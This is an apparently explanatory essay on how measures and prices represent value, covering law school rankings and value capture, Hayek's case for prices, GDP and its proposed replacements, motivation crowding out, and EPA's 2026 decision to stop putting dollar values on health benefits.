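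Nguyen uses an old English unit of land, the hide, to explain why institutions produce such measures. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family. It was smaller where the soil was fertile, so only local people could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add up acres without knowing anything about the soil. Drawing on Porter's history of quantification, Nguyen argues that large institutions need measures that people with little shared background can understand, compare and add together, and that they get these measures by removing whatever depends on local knowledge. He doubts that a better metric would solve the problem, because the rigidity that makes a measure useful to an institution also makes it a poor fit for any particular person.

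Nguyen gives several reasons why people adopt these measures as their own. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe what they can process easily, and numbers are easy to process because they are familiar. Scores also offer a pleasure that Nguyen knows from his work on games. Players know exactly what to aim for and how well they are doing, so they are briefly free of the conflicts in ordinary values. A shared score also makes choices easier to defend. It is quicker for an applicant to tell her family that she got into the twelfth-best school in the country than to explain why a seminar on housing law moved her.

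On Nguyen's view, an applicant who adopts the U.S. News ranking as her goal loses the chance to fit her values to her own life. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people try out goals and learn from boredom, interest or misery whether those goals suit them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he aimed at harder and harder grades and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs, tried to move with more control, and came home happy. An applicant cannot adjust the U.S. News formula in this way. Because the loss lies in the poor fit, it occurs even if she adopted the ranking freely.

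This argument is stronger for climbing than for law school. A climber can revise his goal every weekend, but most students choose a law school once and get feedback only after they have paid the fees. An applicant who ignored the ranking would also have little chance to learn by trial and error. She could still reflect beforehand on what she wanted, and Nguyen thinks the variety of schools used to prompt people to do that.

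Nguyen does not think value capture is always a mistake. Vaccination campaigns, for example, need a target that everyone understands. He also describes helping to set targets for his university's humanities departments. The participants asked for 5% more posts and a more diverse faculty but left out creativity, which nobody could track over the years. Since they chose these targets themselves, the narrowing of values came from the scale of the effort, a problem he calls value swamping. He proposes keeping large-scale measures for large-scale projects and letting smaller groups and individuals set other values for themselves.

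### Replies from defenders of rankings

Nguyen writes that before the ranking, applicants read about schools' missions, visited schools and talked to people. This was far easier for an applicant with lawyers in the family than for one who had never met a lawyer. A magazine that compared every school, even badly, helped the second applicant. Fewer than 5% of the administrators in Sauder and Espeland's study thought the ranking had done good overall, but some of its critics admitted that it had made them find out whether their graduates had jobs. One supporter remarked that a dean could once "pontificate about how great his program was" when there were no figures to check his claims against.

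The reputations that rankings replaced were also crude. For its 1987 ranking, U.S. News asked 183 deans to name the ten best schools, received 96 replies and counted the mentions. The resulting list showed which schools deans had heard of and admired, but it did not help students choose among the rest.

Some people also resisted the later ranking. One dean told each entering class that the school was proud to be in the bottom quarter, because it took chances on students who then went into public service. He said leaving the bottom tier would make him nervous.

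### Capture or ordinary incentives?

Nguyen accepts that incentives may explain what the schools did. Administrators who ignored the ranking risked losing applicants and donations, so they could chase rank without valuing it. But he thinks most applicants came to care about rank directly, and he relies on Espeland and Sauder's *Engines of Anxiety*, a later book based on more than 200 interviews, to support this.

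The 2007 report gives some support to a different explanation. Students said that one of their main reasons for following the ranking was that they expected employers to use it. If employers do, a student who wants a good job should follow it too, even if the formula is nonsense, because it lets students and employers coordinate on the same schools. One administrator doubted that hiring committees cared whether a school was 41st or 47th. But a student who gives up a better-suited school for those six places may be mistaken about employers rather than subject to value capture.

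Research on managers draws a similar distinction. The Inexact Sciences' *Surrogation* credits Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler with the term surrogation, for managers who lose sight of a strategy and pursue the measure meant to represent it. The essay distinguishes changing one's behaviour to suit a measure from coming to regard the measure as what it represents. A manager who earns a bonus for high customer-survey scores will try to raise them in either case, so her behaviour while the bonus lasts cannot show which has happened.

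An experiment could distinguish changed values from responses to incentives. Researchers would pay one group for a score and another for the underlying goal, then stop the payments and ask both groups to choose between an option that serves the goal and one that scores better. If the first group still preferred the higher-scoring option, knowing that it served the goal less well, incentives alone would not explain the choice. Asking people what they value would be a weaker test, because Nguyen's academic would still claim to value truth.

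For law schools, the best evidence would come from applicants who have little to gain from rank, such as those with a job waiting in a family firm. If they knew that rank would help them little and still gave up a school that suited them for one a few places higher, value capture would be the better explanation. The new formula offers another test, because it probably changed schools' ranks faster than employers changed their hiring. Applicants who use rank only to get jobs should discount those changes once they know that employers discount them, whereas captured applicants would think a school had become better as soon as it rose.

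## What market prices and money add up, and what they leave out

The editors of U.S. News chose the weights in their ranking formula, so a dean who disliked the weights knew who was responsible. Market prices also put unlike things on one scale, but in a competitive market no single person sets them. If a loaf costs £2 and a bus ticket costs £4, a shopper can give up two loaves for one journey. That rate results from the decisions of many people who never discussed it. Some economists think nobody has found a better way than market prices to deal with people who want different things.

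### Hayek's case for prices

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He wrote that if one mind knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. No planner knows all this. The knowledge is held by people like the shipper who knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, or the manager who knows of an idle machine, and much of it soon goes out of date. Statistics cannot convey it to a ministry, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision.

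In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, and its price rises. Manufacturers who can easily use something else do so, and the others pay more and use less. Demand for the substitutes then increases and their prices rise too, so the adjustment reaches people who have never bought tin. Hardly any of them need to know why tin became scarcer. A planner who wanted the same result would have to ask every factory how badly it needed its tin, and each would have a reason to exaggerate.

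Prices also let people cooperate without agreeing about values. A nurse who takes the bus every day and a retired man who takes it once a month will both adjust their spending until one more journey is worth about two more loaves to them. At that point, for each of them,

value of one more journey ÷ value of one more loaf = £4 ÷ £2 = 2

and no swap of bread for bus tickets could benefit both. They still live very differently, and neither has had to justify it to the other. A monastery and a nightclub can buy electricity from the same company on the same basis. The council in the library example had no such option, because it had to give a shelter visit one weight for the whole town.

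Hayek concedes that these adjustments are never perfect and that prices work less well as they become more rigid. He was comparing prices with central planning, and his argument about the use of scattered knowledge is very strong. But it assumes that people have money to spend on what they value, and it does not show that money is fairly distributed among them.

### Two bidders for one medicine

Economists measure how much a good matters to someone by her willingness to pay, the most money she would give up for it. This depends on how much she wants the good and also on how much money she has. Suppose a pharmacist has one dose of a medicine, and two people want it:

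| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | £1,000,000 | £4,000 |
| What happens without the medicine | Two weeks in bed | Loses his sight |
| Share of savings the bidder would give up | 1% | 75% |
| Highest bid | £10,000 | £3,000 |

The pharmacist sells to Ann, whose bid is more than three times Ben's, although Ben needs the medicine far more. If they had equal savings of £502,000 each, and each would give up the same share of savings as before, Ann would bid £5,020 and Ben £376,500. Ben would then be the higher bidder, with no change in either illness.

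To measure how much more the medicine benefits Ben, an economist has to assume how the value of an extra pound changes with wealth. A common assumption is that an extra pound matters half as much to someone with twice as much money. The medicine's benefit to a bidder is then the natural logarithm (ln) of the ratio of their savings to what they would have left after paying their highest bid. For Ann this is ln(1,000,000 ÷ 990,000), or about 0.01. For Ben it is ln(4,000 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.39, which is 138 times as much. Other assumptions would change how much more Ben benefits, but few would show Ann benefiting more.

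The result also depends on who owns the dose at the start. If Ben already had it, the relevant figure would be his willingness to accept, the least he would sell it for. On the same assumption, that would be £12,000. Ann would not pay that much, so Ben would keep the medicine, even though he could not buy it if he started without it. The economics paper *Contingent Valuation* makes the general point that whether to measure willingness to pay or willingness to accept depends on who has the property right.

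Many economists would say that the fault lies in the distribution of money, and that the remedy is to transfer money and leave prices alone. If Ann gave Ben £10,000, he would bid 75% of £14,000, which is £10,500, and she would bid £9,900. He could also spend the gift on something he wanted more. A high price also encourages manufacturers to make a second dose. This is a good answer if somebody actually makes the transfer. Otherwise, willingness to pay gives more weight to the wants of rich people, including when officials use it to price a small reduction in the risk of death or the survival of a wetland.

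### What a price leaves out

Even if everyone had equal wealth, prices would still have faults. A sale needs the consent of only the buyer and seller, so the price can leave out harm to anyone else. For example, a dye works may save £100 a batch by tipping its waste into a river, but cost the laundry downstream £150. The cloth is cheaper, and its buyers see no sign of the harm. A government can correct this with a tax of £150 a batch, or with tradable permits like those now used for carbon, but someone has to estimate the harm without a market price to go by.

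Things that nobody owns have no seller to charge for them. The price of cod from the open sea covers the boat, the fuel and the crew's wages, but not the loss of fish that would otherwise have bred. A skipper who leaves some behind for next year is likely to lose them to another boat. Clean air poses a related problem, because nobody can sell it to one resident of a city without supplying the neighbours free.

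Infants, people not yet born and animals have no money, so they cannot bid. Others can pay on their behalf, as parents do, but the amount depends on the payer's affection and means. A forest owner may hold back timber because she expects a good price for it in thirty years, so the wants of future buyers have some influence today, but the interests of people born in three hundred years have almost none.

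A price contains no information about why people buy. Hayek saw this as an advantage, because a factory can respond to a rise in the price of tin without knowing whether a mine has closed. But the cause often matters to anyone judging the result. Wheat prices may rise because a harvest has failed or because drivers are burning more wheat as fuel, and a government deciding whether to send food aid needs to know which. No tax or transfer can add this information to a price. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson goes further, arguing that people value goods in different ways as well as in different amounts.

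### GDP and the search for a replacement

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. For anything sold on a market, statisticians multiply the quantity by the price and add the results:

GDP = (price₁ × quantity₁) + (price₂ × quantity₂) + …

GDP is a weighted sum like the library's, with market prices as the weights. Anything without a price has a weight of zero unless statisticians make an exception, as they do for free public services, which they value at the cost of providing them. If two parents look after each other's toddlers instead of their own, and each pays the other £300 a week, GDP rises by £600 a week, though the amount of care is the same. If a country fells a forest and sells the timber, the sale adds to GDP, but statisticians don't subtract the loss of the forest. Spending on cleaning up a polluted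 river also adds to GDP.

The economist Simon Kuznets, who helped to design national income accounts, warned in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) quotes him and gives recent examples. In Eastern Africa, median GDP per person rose from $509 to $846 a year while an index of how much native biodiversity survives fell from 73% to 68%. GDP alone would not show that loss, though these figures do not prove that growth caused it.

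The UN Secretary-General appointed the group in May 2025, after member states asked for measures to complement GDP, and it published its report a year later. It proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, nearly half of them from the Sustainable Development Goals. Several address the gaps described above, including the share of time people spend on unpaid housework and care. Another would record a country's land, water, soil and minerals as assets, so that running them down would appear as a loss. The group also wants separate indicators for environmental limits, because a single total of a country's wealth can rise while its forests disappear if it builds enough roads to offset the loss. It also thinks that violations such as torture cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and asks for legal and institutional safeguards in addition to metrics.

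A dashboard with mixed results, like the council's table of library figures, does not provide an overall assessment. The group therefore recommends developing one or more headline numbers, but its members did not agree on any. The simpler of the two possibilities they describe adjusts household income per person down in countries where inequality is above a fixed reference level, and up where it is below. The broader one also lowers a country's figure when its health, environment or other conditions fall short of a benchmark, which requires judging how much income each shortfall is worth.

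Governments are divided on this as well, and by late 2026 the United Nations had a detailed proposal but no agreed measure. More than 160 submissions contributed to a discussion paper that went to member states in September (United Nations, 2026). Some of the views in the paper favour having no headline number, some favour a few, and others favour a single index. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data. Spain and Malaysia are leading the next phase of talks, which began on 10 November 2026 and should end in negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

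Another practical advantage of GDP is that many countries publish it every quarter, whereas several of the 31 indicators appear two to four years late. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP says that growth has helped pay for schools and health systems, and wants governments to keep GDP alongside the new indicators.

### The day-care fine

A payment or penalty can also change behaviour in unexpected ways by weakening a moral or social motive that people already had. Economists call this motivation crowding out. The most famous evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents missed the 4 p.m. pick-up time.

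Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. Averages worked out from the researchers' figures for each centre show what happened:

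| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. The service was also cheap. A babysitter in Israel then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came after half past four.

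Gneezy and Rustichini also discuss at length an explanation that does not involve guilt. The contract with parents did not mention lateness, so a parent who came late too often might have feared an unspecified but serious response, such as the centre refusing to keep the child. Once the manager announced a fine, parents had reason to think nothing worse would happen. They tested this over a few weeks by coming late more often. When the fine ended, they had no reason to forget what they had learned. The counts of late parents fit both explanations, so the study is better evidence that a small fine can backfire than that it destroys a moral motive.

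The study is also small. It covered ten centres in one part of one city, six of them with the fine, and observed them for only four weeks after the fine ended. In online surveys that describe a similar day-care centre, people say that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. These hypothetical answers may not match what parents do, but they are a reason for caution. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they think a very large one might well have stopped the lateness.

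### Nuclear waste and blood

A Swiss survey reported in Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) gives more direct evidence about civic duty. Interviewers asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, and then asked again with an offer of money. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another survey of 206 residents. Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013) puts the annual payment at about six weeks' average salary, and says that people generally thought such a site could be dangerous and would make their homes less valuable.

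Larger sums did not win more people over, which suggests that they were not refusing in order to get a better offer. In an earlier paper, *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard*, Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger (1996) attributed the fall to a loss of public spirit and to people's rejection of what they saw as bribes. People may also have taken a generous offer as a warning about the danger. These were answers to an interviewer, and nobody received money or lived beside a waste site as a result.

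Frey and Oberholzer-Gee trace the idea to the British social researcher Richard Titmuss, who claimed in 1970 that paying people for blood undermines their sense of civic duty and makes them less willing to give. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow replied, assuming that payment simply adds to a donor's existing altruism. Later field evidence mostly supports them on the number of donations. In 2012 Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reported on nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and a field experiment. Rewards attracted more donors, and more valuable rewards attracted even more, without increasing the share of people ineligible to give.

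A substantial part of the increase came from donors who would otherwise have gone to a neighbouring drive that offered no reward, so the total supply of blood rose by less than donations at the rewarded drives did. The rewards were also things like T-shirts and gift cards, which a donor can take as thanks, so Titmuss may still be right about some cash payments. But his general claim that rewards reduce donation does not fit this evidence.

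### When a payment weakens a motive

A numerical example illustrates the disagreement between Titmuss and the economists. Suppose a resident gives her sense of duty a weight of 30 and the burden of living near the waste site a weight of 25, so she accepts the site. If a payment of 10 simply adds to her duty, her reasons to accept total 40 and she accepts more readily. If the payment also reduces the weight of her duty to 10, the total is only 20 and she refuses. A payment of 20 would then raise the total to 30, and she would accept.

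In this model, a payment backfires when it is small compared with the motive it displaces, and a big enough payment always works. This fits both the day-care fine and traffic penalties, which are much larger. The fine for running a red light in Israel was 1,000 shekels at the time, a hundred times the day-care fine. In *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine rose. Drivers are unlikely to take such a fine as permission, because the law plainly condemns the act.

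The Swiss answers fit less well, since larger offers had no more success. Some residents apparently objected to the offer itself. The effect of a payment therefore depends on what it means to people as well as on its size. A payment is more likely to weaken a motive when people were already acting from duty or goodwill and take the money as a bribe or as permission to do something they used to avoid. This is less likely when they see the money as thanks, or when they had little moral motive to lose. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000), a survey of the evidence, likewise concludes that payments and penalties can strengthen a motive under some conditions and weaken it under others.

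### Paying in hours

Time banks, which the American lawyer Edgar Cahn promoted from the 1980s, use hours instead of money as their unit. A member earns one credit for an hour spent helping someone and can exchange it for an hour of help from any other member, whatever kind of work each hour involves.

Suppose a plumber charges £60 an hour and a childminder £12. The childminder must work five hours to pay for one hour of plumbing with money, but only one hour to pay with time credits. The credits remove the difference in price between their skills, along with some useful information. The plumber may have spent years in training, and plumbers may be scarce, but the credits give nobody a reason to train as one. A plumber who can earn £60 elsewhere also has a reason to stay away, so members may wait a long time to have a pipe mended, as Hayek would have expected.

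Time credits count some things that money leaves out. An hour spent sitting with a lonely neighbour has no price and adds nothing to GDP, but in a time bank it earns as much as an hour of legal advice. Someone without a job can get help in exchange for his time. Time credits still leave out differences between hours, since an hour is easier to spare for a retired man than for a mother with two jobs, and an hour of gardening is more pleasant than an hour of unblocking drains.

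If the pharmacist sold the dose for hours of work, and Ann and Ben each had 1,000 spare hours and bid the same shares of them as before, Ann would bid 10 hours and Ben 750. Ben would get the medicine, because Ann's million pounds would no longer help her. But if Ben were too ill to work, he would have no hours to offer, and Ann would get the medicine again.

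## Pricing deaths and nature in cost-benefit analysis

Nobody sells clean air, so officials deciding how much power companies should spend on filters have no market price to go by. American agencies use cost-benefit analysis, which converts a rule's good and bad effects into dollars and subtracts the costs from the benefits. McCabe (2026), in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, traces the practice to 1981, when President Reagan told agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs, as far as the law allowed. A 1993 order from President Clinton, still in force, also tells them to consider benefits that are hard to quantify. McCabe helped write pollution rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The main benefit of many of these rules is fewer deaths, so the analysis needs a dollar figure for a death.

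### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that polluted air gives each of 100,000 people a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying this year, and that each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the result the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = payment per person ÷ reduction in risk per person = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

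If cleaning the air cost $6 million, each person could pay $60 for something worth $100 to them. If it cost $15 million, each would have to pay $150, and they would rather keep the money and accept the risk.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, stress that the figure is not the value of a human life. It does not imply that anyone would agree to die for $10 million. It also does not apply to large risks, since hardly anyone who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death could pay $5 million to avoid a 1-in-2 risk.

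Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, from what people spend on safer cars and bike helmets, and from surveys. Each method has weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous a job is, and people answering surveys have trouble with tiny probabilities. *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (Hammitt and Graham, 1999) found that when the reduction in risk is larger, the amount people offer rises much less than proportionally. If someone would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and also $100 to remove a 5-in-100,000 risk, the implied value is $10 million in the first case and $2 million in the second.

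### How EPA counted deaths from fine particles

Fine particles (PM2.5) are no more than 2.5 micrometres across, and many come from burning fuel. To value a rule that reduces them, EPA estimated the change in emissions, modelled how the pollution would spread, and used studies comparing death rates in cleaner and dirtier places to work out how many deaths the rule would prevent. It then multiplied that number by the value of a statistical life.

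Suppose a rule lowers fine particles by one microgram per cubic metre in a city with 9,000 deaths a year. *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population* (Di et al., 2017) found that each extra microgram raised older Americans' death rate by about 0.7%. If that holds for the whole city, the rule prevents about 63 deaths a year, worth $630 million at $10 million each.

In 2024 EPA lowered the national limit on the annual average concentration of fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air to 9. It said this would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring net health benefits of up to $46 billion, and as much as $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. If avoiding a death is valued at $10 million, avoiding 4,500 is worth $45 billion, which is nearly all of the benefit.

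EPA could not legally use these dollar figures to set the limit, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency must set national air quality standards to protect health, without considering cost. But EPA put the figures in the first paragraph of its press release, and Hubbell and Krupnick regard such analyses as a critical part of how the agency justifies its rules to the public.

### EPA's decision in 2026

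In January 2026, EPA issued a rule on the gas turbines that generate electricity and drive pipelines. In the accompanying *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the agency said it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". It said it would still estimate emissions in tons, and would return to dollar values once it had enough confidence in the modelling.

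EPA said that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision, because it had published single estimates when the science supported reporting only ranges or tons of emissions. It listed doubts about how death rates respond to pollution, how to value deaths and how to discount future benefits. It especially criticized a shortcut that assigns the same average benefit to every ton of pollution cut, although a ton released near a city harms more people than one released in a desert. It also questioned whether it should count health gains in places that already meet the national standards, and noted that reductions in fine particles and ozone had accounted for most of the benefits even of rules aimed at other pollutants.

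A spokeswoman said that "not monetizing" did not mean "not considering or not valuing" the effect on health, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026). Critics replied that in practice it did. Slate's *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026) reported in August that EPA had stopped estimating both the number of lives saved and their value, and had extended the approach to other pollutants.

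Hubbell and Krupnick answer each of EPA's reasons. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's software for these estimates, so he is defending his own work, but much of the reply is easy to check. The software produces ranges as well as single estimates, and for deaths from fine particles EPA used to publish separate results from two leading studies. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, also says in Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that an agency that is unsure can publish a range. Hubbell and Krupnick add that EPA still gave costs in dollars, even though costs are uncertain too.

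They reply that the national standard is a policy choice about how much risk to allow, and that most experts think harm continues at concentrations below it. They concede that the estimates become less certain at those levels. They also defend counting benefits from reductions in pollutants that a rule does not target, citing the American speed limit of 55 miles an hour. It was introduced in 1974 to save fuel, but it also prevented road deaths, which an analyst would have no good reason to ignore.

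EPA's complaint about the per-ton shortcut has some merit, but it is a reason to improve the modelling. A month after the turbine rule, EPA published an analysis that used a detailed atmospheric model instead of the shortcut but still put no dollar value on health.

### How a missing number counts as zero

That analysis, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026), concerns limits on mercury and other toxic metals from power plants that burn coal and oil. EPA had tightened these limits in 2024 and was now undoing most of the change. Its comparison of costs and benefits for 2028 to 2037 comes to this:

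| Effect of the repeal | Value |
|---|---|
| Lower costs for power companies | $670 million |
| 76 to 1,500 more pounds of mercury a year | no figure |
| 0.4 to 7 more tons of other toxic metals a year | no figure |
| Harm from more fine particles, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide | no figure |

For the pollutants that the limits cover, EPA reported the cost savings as the net benefits. It would have reached the same figure by valuing the extra mercury at zero. The document describes the damage mercury does, but a harm described only in words does not change the total, however serious it is.

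The environmental lawyer Richard Revesz objects in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits are easier to ignore when only the costs are in dollars. He adds that assuming no harm does not mean there is none.

The loss of information is less obvious in the turbine rule, where the final analysis does not show how much health EPA gave up by weakening its draft. The draft would have required catalytic equipment to remove nitrogen oxides from most new turbines, and EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024) compared its costs and benefits in dollars. The final rule requires that equipment only for large, heavily used turbines. Compared with the old rule, it saves companies $34 million to $87 million and slightly reduces nitrogen oxides by 2032.

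Outsiders can still produce estimates. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, estimated that repealing standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion in air pollution harm. Courts now face the question of whether EPA may leave such figures out, because health groups and a coalition of states challenged the mercury repeal in March 2026. According to The National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026), the duty to analyse benefits fully comes mainly from presidential orders and guidance, but a court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem.

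### Asking people to price an oil spill

Wages and the price of bike helmets give economists some evidence of how people value small risks of death. Markets offer no such evidence of what people would pay to keep seabirds alive on a coast they will never visit. Economists call this passive-use value and measure it with contingent valuation surveys, which describe a plan to protect something and ask what people would pay for it.

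The most influential of these surveys followed the wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. The state hired a team led by the economist Richard Carson. Interviewers visited 1,043 people across the country and described a programme of escort ships that would prevent a second such spill over the next ten years. They asked each person whether they would vote for the programme if it cost their household a stated one-off tax. The team varied the amount between households to measure how support fell as the price rose. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values Resulting from the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1992) estimated that the median household would pay about $31. Multiplied by about 91 million households, this came to $2.8 billion. Exxon had already settled the state and federal governments' claims for about $1 billion.

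The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, asked a panel to judge the method. Its chairmen were Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, the economists who had disputed Titmuss's claims about blood. Their 1993 report accepted that a careful survey could be a starting point for a court assessing damages, and set strict conditions:

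- Interview a random sample, preferably face to face.
- Ask people to vote for or against a specific plan at a specific price, and let them decline to answer.
- Ask what they would pay to prevent a loss, which gives a lower figure than asking what they would accept to put up with it.
- Remind them that the money would come out of their other spending, and that similar natural places exist.
- Show that people would pay more for a bigger benefit.

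The last condition addressed a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, published in *Contingent Valuation: A Critical Assessment* (1993). They asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Different groups were told the plan would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and their average offers were $80, $78 and $88. On average, then, the first group valued a bird at 4 cents and the last at less than a twentieth of a cent. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had suggested in 1992 that people answering such questions are buying the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause. If so, the offers reflect a feeling about birds, and dividing them by the number of birds makes no sense.

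Exxon paid for the bird study, just as Alaska had paid for Carson's. Carson replied that the study's design made this result likely. It used a short questionnaire in shopping malls, which described the birds to different groups as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population, and these may have seemed much the same to respondents. He argued that most studies that test whether people offer more for larger benefits find that they do. In *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative when Prices Aren't Available* (2012), he also defended the method by comparing survey estimates with people's actual behaviour. An earlier review that he led had made 616 such comparisons, and the survey estimates were on average about 11% lower than those based on behaviour. But those studies covered goods like fishing trips, where people's spending gives some evidence of value, so they cannot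 show that answers about an unvisited coast are accurate.

The economist Jerry Hausman, who had edited the book containing the bird study, replied in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012). He argued that people overstate what they would pay when no one will collect the money, and that the large gap between what they would pay and what they would accept in compensation suggests they have no settled value to report. He also wanted a stricter test than whether people offer more for a larger benefit, one that surveys seldom apply. If someone would pay $50 to save one lake and, having paid, another $40 to save a second, she should offer $90 to save both.

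Hausman concluded that having no number is better than having a bad one, and would leave such decisions to experts and elected officials. Carson replied that if passive use has no number, decision-makers tend to treat it as worth nothing. The bird study shows that a poor survey can produce figures unrelated to the size of the benefit. It does not discredit surveys that meet the panel's conditions, but even those are better evidence that people care about a place than of how much they care.

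### Wealth, discounting and rights

Other critics object to pricing lives and nature even when the figures are accurate. The economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling made the best-known version of this argument in *Priceless* (2004). Cass Sunstein, who had run the White House office that reviews regulations, defended cost-benefit analysis in *Valuing Life* (2014). In *Retaking Rationality* (2008), Revesz and Michael Livermore accepted many complaints about how agencies had used the method but wanted environmentalists to improve it rather than reject it.

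Ackerman and Heinzerling object that willingness to pay depends on wealth, so an analysis based on it could justify putting pollution where poor people live. EPA has used one average value for all Americans, which avoids the worst form of this problem. Sunstein adds that it matters who pays for the protection. If workers would give up $50 to remove a risk, and a rule removes it but lowers their wages by $100, valuing their lives like those of richer people has made them worse off by their own judgment. This argument is weaker for air pollution, because people downwind of a power plant often don't pay for its filters.

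Defenders also disagree about whether to value everyone's life equally. In 2002 the EPA tried an alternative calculation that valued people over 70 at 37% less than younger adults, and dropped it the next year after protests. Revesz and Livermore oppose such reductions. Sunstein argued in *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay* (2004) for counting the years of life a rule saves, which would also give less weight to the old. The choice greatly affects rules on fine particles, because most of the people they kill are elderly.

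Discounting reduces future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay:

value today = future value ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

If preventing a death now is worth $10 million, preventing one in 100 years is worth $520,000 today at a discount rate of 3% a year. At 7%, the other rate that American agencies have commonly used, it is worth about $11,500, so preventing one death now counts for as much as preventing 868 in a century. Ackerman and Heinzerling think this makes serious harm to future people look trivial. Revesz and Livermore agree with them about people not yet born, but defend discounting within one person's life, since most people would rather face a risk of cancer in 30 years than the same risk now. Sunstein and Arden Rowell, in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits* (2007), reply that agencies discount money rather than lives, and that giving future generations a fair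 share is a separate duty, which an agency should not try to meet by changing the discount rate. But if nobody takes on that duty, deaths in future generations count only at their discounted value.

Ackerman and Heinzerling's deepest objection concerns rights. Nobody can buy permission to kill someone, for $10 million or any other price, and they ask why a company should be able to do something similar when its victims are anonymous. Sunstein accepts that people may have a right not to face large risks, whatever it costs to remove them. He denies that this right extends to very small risks, because every car journey puts strangers at some risk and no government could afford to remove all such risks. Revesz and Livermore make the more practical reply that presidents of both parties require cost-benefit analysis, so environmentalists who refuse to take part leave the analysis to industry's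 economists.

Events since 2024 give both sides some support. The law behind the fine-particle standard forbids EPA to consider cost, which is close to treating clean air as a right. The National Law Review's *EPA’s Lower PM2.5 NAAQS Survives D.C. Circuit Review* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the standard in June 2026, although EPA wanted it overturned. For the turbine and mercury rules, where EPA may weigh costs, leaving out dollar figures for health made weaker limits look like a clear gain.

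### False precision and omission

EPA was right that its earlier figures could mislead by seeming too precise. Its 2024 press release gave the top of the range, and "$77 for every dollar" doesn't show how much that ratio depends on which study of death rates EPA used and the value it gave to each death. But removing the dollar figures implied a value of zero, which almost nobody believes is correct.

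Break-even analysis avoids some of both problems by calculating how large the missing benefit or harm would have to be to change the decision. The mercury repeal saves companies about $78 million a year. At $10 million per death, about eight extra deaths a year would cancel that saving, even if the mercury itself did no damage.

EPA's maps show changes in fine particles on a scale that runs to a thousandth of a microgram per cubic metre. About 3 million Americans die each year, so if the air everywhere worsened by that much and death rates rose by 0.7% per microgram, about 21 more people would die. The actual changes vary from place to place and may average much less, so this rough calculation shows only that the repeal could do either more harm than good or more good than harm. EPA had already modelled the air, and it could have published an estimated range of deaths beside the $78 million,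 with or without a price for each death.

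## Trading units for carbon and biodiversity

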